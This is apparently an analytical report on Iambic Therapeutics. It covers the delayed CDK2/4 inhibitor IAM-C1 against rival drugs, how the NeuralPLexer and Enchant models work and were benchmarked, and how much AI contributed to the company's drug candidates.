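Such a molecule would be hard to make because CDK4 and CDK6 share about 70% of their amino acids and have almost identical ATP pockets, while CDK2 is more distantly related to both. IAM-C1 has to bind CDK2 and CDK4 but not CDK6. It also has to avoid CDK1, which closely resembles CDK2 and which nearly all dividing cells need. Iambic attributes the drug's profile to "novel structural engagement", but has not described how the molecule binds or released a crystal structure.

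IAM-C1 may be a quinazoline. BioWorld's *Iambic Therapeutics patents new CDK inhibitors for ovarian and breast cancer* (2024) reported on 28 February that Iambic had disclosed a set of quinazolines in a patent application. A quinazoline is a pair of fused rings that fits the ATP pocket of many kinases, and chemists built lapatinib and tucatinib around one. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so Iambic had probably made some of these compounds by the summer of 2022.

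The two cancers named in the disclosure match the intended uses of IAM-C1, but BioWorld does not identify the drug as one of the disclosed compounds. It describes the compounds as inhibitors of "CDK2 and/or CDK4 and/or CDK6". Patent applications are often this broad, so the wording is not evidence that IAM-C1 either blocks or spares CDK6.

The accounts of the company's IPO filing by pharmaphorum and nexi.fund include no experimental results for IAM-C1.

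### Three years on the way to the clinic

When Iambic raised $100 million in October 2023, Fierce Biotech described IAM-C1 and IAM1363, a HER2 drug then called IAM-H1, as "closing in on human testing". The first patient received IAM1363 five months later, and IAM-C1 was supposed to follow.

| Date | What Iambic or others reported about the CDK2/4 programme |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | One of two lead candidates that new financing would move towards the clinic |
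| February 2024 | Disclosure of the quinazoline compounds |
| June 2024 | A "potential first-in-class" drug, under study, in a financing that added $50 million |
| November 2025 | Expected to enter the clinic, apparently in the near term |
| December 2025 | More trials expected soon, with no programmes named |
| October 2026 | Money set aside for a Phase 1/2 trial; no IND mentioned |

The June 2024 description comes from Iambic's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2024). The Pharma Letter's undated profile, *Iambic Therapeutics*, lists IAM-C1 at the "discovery/IND-enabling stage", which would mean the safety studies needed for an IND were under way or had not started.

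Iambic came closest to giving a public deadline in November 2025, when it announced a private financing and quoted its chief executive, Tom Miller, as anticipating "our KIF18A and CDK2/4 programs entering the clinic". The sentence also mentioned additional collaborations on drug discovery and technology, and ended with "in the near term", which Miller most likely meant to cover the trials as well as the collaborations. He gave no month or year for either.

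Five weeks later, Iambic (2025) announced that it would preview its plans at an investor conference in January 2026. The plans included "initiation of additional clinical trials", which the company again expected in the near term.

When Iambic priced its IPO in October 2026, 11 months after Miller's statement, Wu mentioned only the company's first drug as having reached human testing. Since then, nobody has publicly reported a first patient for IAM217 or IAM-C1. IAM217 came closer, with an IND filing reported by nexi.fund, which describes IAM-C1 only as a "candidate" and mentions no filing for it.

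The FDA does not announce INDs when companies file them, so Iambic could have submitted one for IAM-C1 without saying so, though a newly listed company would have good reason to publicize it. Iambic advertises that IAM1363 took about two years from the start of the programme to Phase 1, whereas IAM-C1 was already a named candidate more than three years ago. The company has not explained why IAM-C1 has taken so long. It may have put its money into IAM1363 first, found a problem in animals or replaced an earlier version of the molecule.

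### What rival drugs have shown in patients

Pfizer is targeting CDK4 and CDK2 with separate drugs. Atirmociclib blocks CDK4 far more strongly than CDK6, and tagtociclib blocks CDK2. Other companies have also developed CDK2 inhibitors, and a few drugs block both CDK2 and CDK4. Most of the trials below were small and had no comparison group, and the patients differed between trials.

| Drug | Main targets | Patients | Result |
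|---|---|---|---|
| Atirmociclib with fulvestrant, a hormone therapy | CDK4 | HR+/HER2- breast cancer, after a CDK4/6 inhibitor | Tumours shrank in about 32% of those with measurable disease |
| Tagtociclib alone | CDK2 | 16 with HR+/HER2- breast cancer, after a CDK4/6 inhibitor | 3 responses (19%) |
| BLU-222 alone | CDK2 | Various advanced cancers | One partial response in the first report |
| INCB123667 alone | CDK2 | 37 with ovarian cancer and excess cyclin E1 | 9 responses (24%) |
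| Ebvaciclib | CDK2, CDK4 and CDK6 | Breast and other cancers | Pfizer stopped development |
| Culmerciclib with fulvestrant | CDK2, CDK4 and CDK6 | HR+/HER2- breast cancer, after hormone therapy | Median of 16.6 months before the cancer grew, against 7.5 with fulvestrant alone |

The best evidence for sparing CDK6 comes from atirmociclib. Fewer than 20% of patients in its early trial had severe neutropenia, compared with about two-thirds of patients taking palbociclib. Atirmociclib's response rate also looks good for tumours that had already survived a CDK4/6 inhibitor. In postMONARCH, a randomized trial in similar patients, tumours shrank in 17% of those given abemaciclib with fulvestrant and 7% of those given fulvestrant alone. Liu and colleagues report response rates of 13–20% for newer oral hormone drugs after earlier hormone therapy.

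Pfizer is making a more demanding comparison in FourLight-3, a Phase 3 trial that randomly assigns untreated patients to atirmociclib or an approved CDK4/6 inhibitor, each with the same hormone therapy. If atirmociclib does better, the result would support the CDK6-sparing half of Iambic's argument, but it would also raise the standard IAM-C1 has to beat.

The evidence for blocking CDK2 is more limited. Three of 16 patients responded to tagtociclib, which is compatible with a true response rate of 4% to 46%. The responses are still notable because the patients took the drug without hormone therapy and their tumours had grown despite CDK4/6 inhibitors. The ovarian cancer result for INCB123667 is more informative. Its interval is narrower, at about 12% to 41%, and the drug's developer, Incyte, chose patients by their cyclin E1 levels. The result suggests that the kind of tumour Iambic wants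 to treat with IAM-C1 is vulnerable to blocking CDK2.

CDK2 inhibitors have their own side effects. Nausea, diarrhoea and anaemia were common with tagtociclib, and the anaemia suggests that sparing CDK6 may not fully protect the blood if a drug also blocks CDK2. The FDA partly halted the trial of BLU-222 in early 2023 after some patients had temporary blurred vision and sensitivity to light, but lifted the restriction within months. Blueprint Medicines, which developed BLU-222, later looked for a partner to take the drug further, and Sanofi bought the company in 2025.

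Drugs that block all three kinases have a mixed record. Pfizer was testing ebvaciclib in Phase 2 when Iambic raised money in October 2023, but later dropped it and continued with separate CDK2 and CDK4 inhibitors. Ebvaciclib blocked CDK2, CDK4 and CDK6 about equally in laboratory tests, so its failure is weak evidence of how a molecule that spares CDK6 would perform.

Culmerciclib, from the Chinese company Chia Tai Tianqing, succeeded in Phase 3. However, dalpiciclib, which blocks only CDK4 and CDK6, produced a median of 15.7 months against 7.2 in a similar Chinese trial with fulvestrant. The two drugs' results are too close to show an extra benefit from blocking CDK2. Most of these patients had not yet taken a CDK4/6 inhibitor, so their tumours were less likely to depend on CDK2.

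The nearest rival to IAM-C1 is RGT-419B, from Regor, a company with laboratories in China and the United States. Regor designed it to block CDK4 strongly and CDK2 as well, with much less effect on CDK6. By late 2023, Regor had reported partial responses among its first dozen patients, all of whom had already taken a CDK4/6 inhibitor. In 2024 Genentech, part of Roche, agreed to pay $850 million upfront for Regor's CDK inhibitors. The price suggests that Genentech takes the idea seriously, and it makes it hard for Iambic to keep calling IAM-C1 "potential first-in-class".

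### One molecule for two targets

With two separate pills, doctors can raise the dose of the CDK2 inhibitor while holding the CDK4 inhibitor steady, or pause one if it causes harm. A single molecule fixes the balance between the targets when chemists choose its structure. Suppose IAM-C1 had IC50s of 2 nM for CDK4, 10 nM for CDK2 and 100 nM for CDK6. These are invented figures, and the formula for reversible drugs gives the share of each kinase that it would block:

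| Free drug in the tumour and marrow | CDK4 blocked | CDK2 blocked | CDK6 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 nM | 90% | 64% | 15% |
| 90 nM | 98% | 90% | 47% |

At the lower concentration, the drug would mainly inhibit CDK4 and leave much of the CDK2 activity that could let tumors escape treatment. Blocking that activity would take five times as much drug, which would also block nearly half of CDK6 and reduce the protection for blood cells. Because the drug inhibits CDK2 less strongly than CDK4, its selectivity for CDK2 over CDK6 matters more than its selectivity for CDK4 over CDK6, and it is only tenfold.

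A single pill is simpler to take than two, reaches both targets at the same time, and requires its developer to prove the safety of one new drug instead of two. In breast cancer, it would probably still need to be taken with a hormone therapy, as the approved drugs are.

In the first trial, neutrophil counts could begin to show within weeks whether IAM-C1 spares CDK6 at useful doses. Biopsies taken before and during treatment could show whether it blocks Rb phosphorylation in tumours with high cyclin E. The most persuasive evidence that blocking CDK2 helps would be responses in patients whose cancer had grown despite treatment with a CDK4-selective drug such as atirmociclib, because blocking CDK4 again would be unlikely to explain them.

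## How Iambic's AI models and laboratory work together

Iambic designs its drugs in weekly rounds. Software proposes molecules and predicts their behaviour, robots make some of them, and laboratory tests supply measurements that improve the next round's predictions. The two main AI models are NeuralPLexer, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a drug molecule bound to it, and Enchant, which predicts how a molecule will behave in laboratory tests, animals and people. Both have scored well on published benchmarks, but Iambic's own researchers ran most of those tests. There is also much less evidence about predictions for people than for proteins and cells.

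### One weekly round

Iambic calls each round a design-make-test cycle. pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* describes the system as a closed loop linking AI with automated chemistry and biology. The company's announcements only outline this process, so the details below, including the human decisions, are based on usual practice in drug companies.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What people usually decide |
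|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The target protein, earlier results and a list of desired properties | Thousands of candidate molecules that exist only on a computer | Which properties matter, and which starting molecules to vary |
| Rank | The candidate molecules | Predicted binding shapes and properties, and a short list | Which trade-offs to accept, and which molecules to make |
| Make | The short list and a stock of chemical building blocks | Small purified samples | Which reactions to use, and whether to retry the ones that fail |
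| Test | The samples | Measurements such as IC50s, solubility and breakdown by liver cells | Which tests to run, and which odd results to repeat |
| Retrain | The new measurements, good and bad | An updated model | Whether to continue, change direction or choose a development candidate |

Suppose the software proposes 5,000 variants of a kinase inhibitor. The models narrow them to 200, chemists pick 40, and the robots succeed in making 30. By the end of the week the team has measured all 30. Even the weak compounds are useful, because their results help correct the model where its predictions were too optimistic.

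A conventional team may wait a month or more for each batch of compounds, so it completes perhaps ten rounds a year, while a weekly cycle allows about 50. BioCentury's *Iambic* (2025) links this combination of AI and automation to the company's claim of reaching the clinic in two years. But a week is only long enough for quick tests on proteins and cells. A tumour experiment in mice takes several weeks and a human trial takes years, so the weekly cycle produces almost no data on properties that can only be measured in animals or patients, though it produces plenty on those that quick tests can measure.

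Iambic uses the weekly results to fine-tune Enchant, which means training the existing model a little further on a small set of new data. The same results are less useful for correcting NeuralPLexer, because an IC50 does not show how a molecule sits in the pocket. Determining that usually takes a crystal structure, which is slower to obtain.

### Why the most potent compound may not be the best

A drug has to meet many requirements at once. The table compares three hypothetical compounds, each taken once a day at the same dose. The last two rows use the formula for reversible drugs.

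| | Compound A | Compound B | Compound C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC50 for the target | 1 nM | 4 nM | 10 nM |
| IC50 for an unwanted protein | 50 nM | 4,000 nM | 500 nM |
| Highest and lowest free drug level over a day | 100 and 2 nM | 200 and 80 nM | 250 and 90 nM |
| Target blocked at the lowest level | 67% | 95% | 90% |
| Unwanted protein blocked at the highest level | 67% | 5% | 33% |

Compound A is the most potent, but the body removes half of it about every four hours, so little remains by the next dose. Patients would need nearly ten times as much to block 95% of the target all day, and at its peak that dose would also block about 95% of the unwanted protein. Compound B is the better drug, even though it is only a quarter as potent.

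Fixing one fault often creates another. For example, a greasy group may help a molecule fill the pocket but make it dissolve poorly. A new compound is also unlikely to meet every requirement. If new compounds had a 50% chance of meeting each of eight independent requirements, only one in 256 would meet them all.

Software can screen thousands of designs against all eight properties before anyone makes a sample, and Iambic (2025) presented this as a main use of Enchant's second version. Imperfect predictions can still save work, but a model that is right 80% of the time about each property would be right about all eight for only 17% of compounds, if its errors were independent. The team therefore still has to make and measure its best candidates.

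In November 2026, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a benchmark that covers predictions across competing properties and decisions about which compounds to test next. Enchant's results on a shared test like this would be more informative than another comparison that Iambic designed.

### How NeuralPLexer builds a structure

Qiao, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *State-specific protein-ligand complex structure prediction with a multi-scale deep generative model*, described the first NeuralPLexer. The researchers came from the California Institute of Technology, Nvidia and Entos, now Iambic. The model needs two main inputs: the protein's amino acid sequence, and a map of the drug molecule that lists its atoms, bonds and handedness. (Many molecules have a mirror-image form that behaves differently in the body.)

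The model also uses the output of two others. ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, supplies clues about how each amino acid relates to its neighbours. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, supplies a rough template of the protein's shape.

NeuralPLexer then works in two stages. It first predicts a contact map, a grid showing which parts of the drug lie close to which parts of the protein. It fills in the grid one contact at a time, and each contact influences the next. The selection is partly random, so repeated runs can place the drug in different sites.

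The second stage, called diffusion, turns the contact map into positions for every atom except hydrogen. During training, the researchers took experimentally determined structures, scrambled the atoms with random noise, and trained a network to recover the originals. To make a prediction, the model starts from random positions and reverses the scrambling in small steps. Without the random nudge that NeuralPLexer adds each time, a typical step looks like this:

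new position = predicted position + (new noise level / old noise level) × (old position − predicted position)

Suppose an atom is at 12 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) along one axis, and the network predicts that it belongs at 4 Å. If the noise level falls from 8 to 6, the atom moves to 10 Å. The network then predicts again from the updated positions of all the atoms. If it now predicts 5 Å and the noise falls from 6 to 3, the atom moves to 7.5 Å. When the noise reaches zero, the atom is at the final predicted position.

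NeuralPLexer predicts the shapes of the protein and the drug together, so the pocket can adjust to the molecule. Many older docking programs fit a drug into a rigid protein and can miss a pocket that opens only when the drug binds. NeuralPLexer also gives each amino acid and drug atom a confidence score, which helps chemists decide how far to trust the result.

### Predicting more than one shape of a protein

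Many proteins change shape when a molecule binds. NeuralPLexer can predict a protein's structure with and without the drug, and can produce several structures for each case. Qiao and colleagues demonstrated this with a yeast enzyme with large sections that move when it binds other molecules. They compared the predictions with crystal structures of the empty and occupied enzyme.

The TM-score rates predicted structures of whole proteins from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. NeuralPLexer averaged 0.93 on proteins known to change shape greatly and 0.89 on small-molecule-binding proteins whose structures were recently solved. It beat AlphaFold2 on both sets, and by 11–13% on the parts of the proteins that moved most.

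This ability could be useful for kinases, since a type II inhibitor needs the DFG-out shape. But a high TM-score doesn't guarantee that the model placed the DFG group correctly. The flip moves only a few of the roughly 270 amino acids in a kinase domain, so a prediction could miss it and still score close to 1.

The predictions also do not measure how often a protein takes each shape. If 30 of 100 predicted structures are DFG-out, the real kinase does not necessarily spend 30% of its time in that shape. The model learned mainly from crystal structures, and researchers often crystallize a kinase with a drug that holds it in one shape. Chemists still have to measure the real fraction or estimate it by other methods.

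### How accurate the structures are

The usual measure is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. Researchers line up the predicted and experimental proteins, measure how far each predicted drug atom is from its true position, square the distances, average them and take the square root. For errors of 1, 1 and 3 Å, the RMSD is 1.9 Å. Researchers normally count a prediction as correct if its RMSD is below 2 Å, slightly longer than the bond between two carbon atoms.

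On PDBBind2020, a collection of known protein-drug structures, 39.5% of the first NeuralPLexer's top predictions had an error below 2 Å, compared with 38.2% for DiffDock, a leading AI docking program. NeuralPLexer received the protein's structure but not the location of the pocket where the drug binds. When each method could offer five predictions, a combination of DiffDock and another program, Uni-dock, reached 51.1%, compared with NeuralPLexer's 47.0%. NeuralPLexer had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about two seconds per prediction while DiffDock took 40.

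Iambic announced the model in early 2023 and trained its successor that October, according to Iambic's *Transforming Computational Drug Discovery with NeuralPLexer2*. *NeuralPLexer3* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, which replaces diffusion with a related method called flow matching that needs fewer steps. It also starts from a loosely connected chain instead of scattered atoms. All the researchers on that paper worked for Iambic.

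Their main test was PoseBusters, a set of 308 structures. Their results were close to those of AlphaFold 3, a later Google DeepMind model that also predicts the structures of proteins and drugs together.

| Test | NeuralPLexer3 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters: RMSD below 2 Å | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| PoseBusters: RMSD below 2 Å and a physically possible structure | 78% | 73% |
| Newer structures with an unfamiliar drug or pocket: RMSD below 2 Å | 60.7% | Not reported |
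| Newer structures with a drug permanently bonded to the protein: RMSD below 2 Å | 69.6% | Not reported |

The two models placed drugs equally well, but NeuralPLexer3 produced fewer impossible structures, such as molecules with the wrong handedness. It got the handedness right in 98.8% of cases. This is useful because Jiang et al. (2026), in *PoseX*, found handedness errors in all but one of the models of this type that they tested. The five-point lead over AlphaFold 3 is less certain, because NeuralPLexer3's 95% confidence interval (72% to 81%) includes AlphaFold 3's score.

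The model's confidence scores also help identify its more accurate predictions. Of the more confident half of its PoseBusters predictions, 96.7% had errors below 2 Å, which implies only about 64% for the other half. A team could start designing from the confident predictions and reserve crystallography for the doubtful ones.

Rivals have since reported larger gains. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of unfamiliar structures. Genesis (2026) tested its model Pearl on a protein structure released after the model's training data ended, so Pearl could not have simply memorized that structure. These companies were also testing their own products. But if NeuralPLexer3 is only about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar structures too, it is probably less accurate on them than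 Isomorphic's system. Iambic said in December 2025 that a new version of NeuralPLexer was coming.

Other drug companies can try the models on their own unpublished compounds, which would be a fairer test than a public benchmark. Revolution Medicines, a cancer drug company, is using NeuralPLexer to look for new targets. Robinson (2026) reports in *AbbVie and Iambic* that AbbVie's strategy chief expects Iambic's AI to encourage innovation across AbbVie. Neither partner appears to have published accuracy figures.

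### How Enchant learns from scarce data

Enchant uses plentiful laboratory data to improve predictions of properties with scarce data, such as how a drug behaves in people. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, which learns how the parts of its input relate to one another.

Iambic first trains the model on dozens of public and private sources, including chemical measurements, animal studies and clinical results, then fine-tunes it on whichever property a team wants to predict. Fine-tuning can work with little data because many properties have common causes. For example, liver enzymes that break a molecule down in a dish also tend to remove it from a rat and from a person. A model that has learned from dish and rat data may need only a few human examples to predict how the molecule is removed in people.

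Iambic introduced Enchant in October 2024 (Iambic, 2024) and version 2, which is more than ten times larger, in May 2025. Iambic attributes part of version 2's improvement to its size and expects larger models to do better still. Lambda, a cloud computing company, has since agreed to supply Nvidia hardware for training the next generation. Version 3 followed in September 2026, so the results below come from older models.

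### What the tests of Enchant measured

Iambic ran all of these tests itself. They use three measures:

- Spearman correlation compares the predicted ranking of molecules with the true one.
- Pearson correlation shows how closely predictions and measurements follow a straight line. For both correlations, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.
- AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen molecule from one group above one from another group. A coin toss would score 0.5.

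| Property predicted | Enchant | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in people | 0.74 | 0.58 for the best earlier model | Spearman |
| Strength against many kinases (Kinase200 benchmark) | 0.69 for version 2 | 0.61 for version 1; 0.55 for TxGemma | Median Pearson |
| Effect on MCF-7 breast cancer cells, after training on 12 molecules | 0.45 for version 2 | Lower for TxGemma | Pearson |
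| Fast or slow removal from rats | 0.70 | 0.35 for a test on liver cells | AUC |

A drug's half-life is the time its blood level takes to fall by half, and it helps determine how often patients need a dose. Iambic's *Enchant whitepaper* (2024) tested half-life predictions on the Obach dataset, a standard collection of human drug measurements. The predictions improved as Iambic added laboratory data, then mouse data, then data from larger animals. The company reports strong predictions even after training on human data for only five of the drugs. With so few, the result could depend heavily on which five the researchers chose.

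The score of 0.74 came from training on all available human data. Iambic's *Enchant v2* (2025) gives the same figure, so either the larger model did not improve on this test or the company repeated the earlier result. Iambic also notes that the laboratory data "oftentimes" concern unrelated molecules, which implies that some concern the same drugs or close relatives. Predicting half-life for an entirely new compound would then be harder than it was in this test.

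Version 2 made clearer progress on kinases, with a Pearson correlation of 0.69 on Kinase200. As a rough guide, chemists who made only the molecules it ranked highest would get about 69% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect model would give. With TxGemma, a drug discovery model from Google DeepMind, they would get about 55%. Iambic fine-tuned both models on the same data, but TxGemma is the only outside model whose Kinase200 score it reports.

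Version 2 also beat TxGemma and the first Enchant on every property in a public benchmark from the drug company Biogen. Those properties include solubility, breakdown by liver enzymes and how readily cell pumps expel a molecule, which matters for drugs meant to reach the brain.

Selectivity is harder to predict than potency because it is a ratio of two predictions, each with its own error. If each predicted IC50 is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the ratio is typically wrong by a factor of nearly five. A compound predicted to be 20-fold selective for CDK4 over CDK6 could easily turn out to be only fourfold selective. However, predictions for two closely related kinases may share some errors, which would cancel in the ratio.

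The rat result shows that Enchant can help when a standard test fails, but not that it can generally replace the test. Iambic concluded that Enchant predicted removal from the body better than making a compound and testing it on liver cells, but the company chose a programme in which it had already noticed that results in cells and animals disagreed. The cell test's AUC of 0.35 was worse than chance (0.5), so the test was misleading for these compounds. Reversing its answers would have given 0.65, close to Enchant's 0.70.

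### Where the models fail

Both kinds of model are least reliable on chemistry unlike their training data. NeuralPLexer3 missed the 2 Å threshold about 20% of the time on PoseBusters and 39% when the drug or pocket was unfamiliar. This is a drawback for a drug company because the most valuable molecules often bind in a new way.

A predicted structure can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. In one experiment on other structure predictors, researchers changed the protein so that bulky amino acids filled the pocket and left no room for a drug. The models still placed the drug in the pocket with high confidence. They had apparently learned where drugs usually sit in similar proteins without fully learning the physics that keeps them there.

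The weekly loop can fix some of these errors because every batch adds measurements on the chemistry the team is exploring. But the models select most of the molecules that supply their own new training data, so their predictions may become very accurate for one chemical family without improving for a better one. Teams can reduce this risk by making a few molecules each week for which the model's predictions are uncertain, even though those compounds are less likely to succeed.

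Human data cause the most serious problem because a company cannot produce more of them each week. The Obach dataset covers several hundred drugs, all of which had already looked good enough to give to people. A model trained on it therefore has few examples of compounds that failed earlier or of new types of drug. A model can also rank drugs well while making large errors in the numbers. If it predicted twice the true half-life for every drug, its Spearman correlation would be a perfect 1, but doctors who relied on its predictions would give doses too far apart.

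Iambic announced in 2024 that Enchant "Predicts Clinical Outcomes", but its published human results for the first two versions concern how the body absorbs, distributes and removes drugs. Most cancer drugs that fail in the later stages of testing do so because they control the disease too poorly or cause too much harm. Those outcomes depend on the tumour and the patient as well as the molecule, and the half-life scores don't show that Enchant can predict them.

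## How far AI shaped each of the three molecules

Iambic calls IAM1363 an "AI-designed" drug. The company's software probably helped it find the molecule quickly, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. Biologists had identified all three targets before Iambic worked on them. The company usually credits its platform as a whole without explaining what each model did. Enchant, the model it now promotes most, became public seven months after the first patient took IAM1363.

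### What "AI-designed" can mean

The term "AI drug developer" has no agreed definition. News reports often apply it to Insilico Medicine, Recursion and Relay Therapeutics, which have used computers in different ways. Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Recursion used AI to match an existing compound, REC-994, to a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels. Relay simulated the movements of PI3Kα, a breast cancer target, to learn how mutations activate it, but it found its drug zovegalisib by physically screening a large library of compounds.

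The table therefore breaks the label into six questions. "Documented" means a public record supports the answer, "asserted" means Iambic makes the claim without showing evidence, and "unknown" means neither the company's announcements nor press coverage settles the question.

| Did AI… | IAM1363 | IAM217 | IAM-C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| find the target? | Documented: no. HER2 drugs have been on sale since 1998 | Documented: no. Other groups had linked KIF18A to unstable tumours by 2021 | Documented: no. Approved drugs already blocked CDK4, and Pfizer was testing CDK2 inhibitors |
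| find the starting compound? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| find the binding mode? | Unknown. Iambic reports type II binding, but not who or what proposed it | Unknown. Rivals had already found an allosteric site | Unknown. Iambic claims a new way of binding but has not described it |
| improve the properties? | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
| predict the human dose? | Unknown. The trial used ordinary dose escalation | Unknown | Unknown |
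| choose the patients? | Documented: no. Patients qualify through standard tests for HER2 | Unknown. Iambic has not named its biomarker | Unknown. Biologists already knew that CCNE1 amplification activates CDK2 |

Iambic does not claim to have discovered the targets. When Iambic (2023) announced the IND for IAM1363, its chief scientific officer, Chao Zhang, called blocking HER2 "a well-established mechanism of action". Choosing a proven target made the drug more likely to work, but its success would be weaker evidence of what AI contributed, because many conventionally designed drugs against HER2 also work.

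The same announcement credits the platform with identifying IAM1363, but does not describe the first compound or the changes that followed. *Compounds and methods for modulating HER2* (Kulyk, Wright and colleagues, 2024), an Iambic patent on a family of HER2 compounds, lists six inventors. They do not include the company's founders, Tom Miller and Fred Manby, whose university laboratories produced its original technology, or Matthew Welborn, its head of machine learning in 2022. Their absence is only weak evidence that chemists did most of the work, because US law accepts only people as inventors. The patent would not list a model even if it had suggested the decisive change.

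Iambic also had many experienced drug developers. Endpoints News reported in October 2023 that they made up half of its roughly 60 employees, and that the other half were AI and software engineers. Zhang had previously run Plexxikon, which discovered the kinase drug vemurafenib. Zhang joined Iambic around the autumn of 2022, probably too late to start the HER2 compound family but early enough to influence which member became the drug candidate.

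AI's role would be most interesting in IAM1363's type II binding mode, but Iambic has not said in its announcements how it arrived at that mode. A model might have proposed it. Chemists might instead have designed for it deliberately, since they had known of type II binding from imatinib since the early 2000s. Or Iambic might have found a selective compound first and learned only later how it bound.

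A good test would be a prediction of the human dose that Iambic recorded before the trial and published afterwards, but the company has not announced one.

### Which tools existed in time

Iambic, then called Entos, raised $53 million in July 2021. Its main AI tool was OrbNet, which Inside Quantum Technology's *Entos Collects $53M to Bring Quantum Tech to AI Drug Design* describes as a platform that builds quantum mechanics into drug design. The company also planned to connect OrbNet to laboratory robots.

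OrbNet predicts a molecule's energy. An accurate quantum calculation can take hours for a drug-sized molecule, so OrbNet starts with a much cruder calculation and uses a neural network to correct the result. Chemists can use the energies to check whether a molecule must twist into a strained shape to fit a protein's binding pocket, which would make it bind less tightly. Iambic reported that the method worked well even on molecules very different from those in its training data. But an energy calculation alone does not show where a molecule binds, which other proteins it binds to or how long it lasts in the body.

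| Date | AI tools | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | OrbNet is the main tool | |
| December 2021 to about March 2022 | | Likely start of the HER2 programme |
| August 2022 | | First HER2 patent filing; first CDK filing probably about the same time |
| September 2022 | First paper on NeuralPLexer | |
| April 2023 | | Iambic presents IAM1363 as its first clinical candidate |
| October 2023 | Iambic trains NeuralPLexer2 | IAM-C1 is a lead candidate; first KIF18A filing probably about now |
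| March 2024 | | First patient takes IAM1363 |
| October 2024 | Iambic announces Enchant | |
| April 2025 | | Iambic presents its KIF18A work |
| May 2025 | Enchant version 2 | |
| September 2026 | Enchant version 3 | |
| October 2026 | | Iambic reportedly files the IND for IAM217 |

*Compounds and Methods for Modulating HER2*, a patent-tracking page from Prosecution Insights, dates the first HER2 filing to 22 August 2022. The estimates for CDK and KIF18A assume the usual 18 months between a first filing and publication.

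Given these dates, OrbNet is the most likely of the named models to have helped start the HER2 programme. The paper on NeuralPLexer appeared about a month after the first HER2 filing. Iambic's researchers helped develop that model and could have used an early version, but it may not have contributed to the first compounds. NeuralPLexer was more likely to influence the choice of IAM1363 during the next eight months. Iambic's October 2023 financing announcement, which 1stOncology reprinted, named both models as methods the company had created to drive its discovery platform.

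Iambic had chosen IAM1363 at least 18 months before it announced Enchant, so the model came too late to shape the molecule, although BiopharmaTrend's *Iambic reports early clinical activity of AI-designed HER2 inhibitor* lists it among the tools behind IAM1363. An unannounced earlier version of Enchant might have helped, but Enchant's published test scores don't measure how well such a version worked.

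The same reasoning applies to IAM-C1, unless Iambic has replaced the molecule since BioWorld reported on the programme in *Iambic closes series B financing to advance HER2 inhibitor and CDK2/4 inhibitor* (2023).

IAM217 is the candidate most likely to have benefited from Enchant. Iambic has not disclosed when it chose the molecule, but its first KIF18A poster came six months after Enchant's launch. A BioWorld report from the same month as the poster suggests that chemists had made some of the company's KIF18A inhibitors by late 2023, so Enchant could have helped refine the series without having started it. Enchant's version 3 arrived only weeks before the reported IND filing, far too late to have helped design the drug.

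Laboratory automation may also have contributed. In March 2026 BioWorld attributed IAM1363 to Iambic's "AI/HTE platform". HTE is high-throughput experimentation, which uses automated equipment to make or test many compounds at once. Automation would speed up a programme even if chemists chose every compound themselves, and Iambic has not separated its effect from that of the AI models.

### Two years against six

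Iambic says on its website that IAM1363 went from programme launch to Phase 1 in about two years, compared with an average of about six. It doesn't cite a source for the average or define "launch", which could mean the first discussion of the target, the approval of a budget or the first compound.

Iambic's development times also use different endpoints. In October 2023, Miller counted about 24 months from programme launch to IND submission, according to Endpoints News' *AI-driven biotech Iambic snags $100M to enter the clinic next year*. Iambic announced the submission on 22 December 2023, which puts the launch around December 2021 and the first dose about 27 months later. In October 2025, Iambic gave both "under two years" and "just two years" for the route to the clinic. Counting back from the first dose, that would put the launch around March 2022 or slightly later. The two launch estimates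 differ by only a few months, so "about two years" is fair either way.

The six-year average is plausible for the industry as a whole. In *How to improve R&D productivity*, a 2010 analysis, Paul, Mytelka and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated one year to find active compounds, one and a half to turn them into a promising series, two to optimize that series, and one for safety studies and other preparation, for a total of five and a half years.

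But that average includes new targets, for which chemists have no compounds to start from. For HER2, Iambic could read decades of papers and patents. Leaving out the first year reduces the estimate to four and a half years. If chemists could also take a promising series of compounds from the literature, it falls to three. Iambic's advantage over a conventional programme on the same target might be one to two and a half years, instead of four.

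The time from the start of a project to the first human dose varies widely. AstraZeneca took about four years with osimertinib, an irreversible kinase inhibitor that largely spares normal EGFR, starting work in 2009 and treating the first patient in March 2013. Pfizer took less than a year with nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid, which it began developing in 2020. Pfizer already had a related compound from its earlier work on SARS and spent heavily during an emergency, so few cancer programmes could match that pace. Still, the two examples suggest that two years is fast but achievable with other methods.

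Nearly all the time Iambic saved came before it chose the molecule. It had a candidate by April 2023, at most 16 months after launch, compared with four and a half years in the Lilly estimate. The first dose came 11 months later, which is about the standard year. This fits Iambic's account, since models and robots can speed up design but animal safety studies still take months. Like Iambic, Insilico measured its own programmes, and it reports a similar pace of 12 to 18 months from the start of a project to a candidate, with 60 to 200 compounds made for each.

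Iambic's other two candidates have progressed more slowly than IAM1363. IAM-C1 is an especially useful comparison because Iambic probably filed its first CDK and HER2 patents at about the same time, with the same tools. IAM1363, the HER2 drug, reached a patient 19 months after its filing. More than four years after the CDK filing, nobody has reported a patient taking IAM-C1. Whatever the reason for the delay, access to the platform was not enough to get both drugs to patients within two years.

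About three years passed between IAM217's likely first patent filing and its reported IND, and the programme must have started before the filing. In September 2026 pharmaphorum reported that Iambic expected to apply before the end of the year to test both IAM217 and IAM-C1 in people. No application for IAM-C1 was public by early December.

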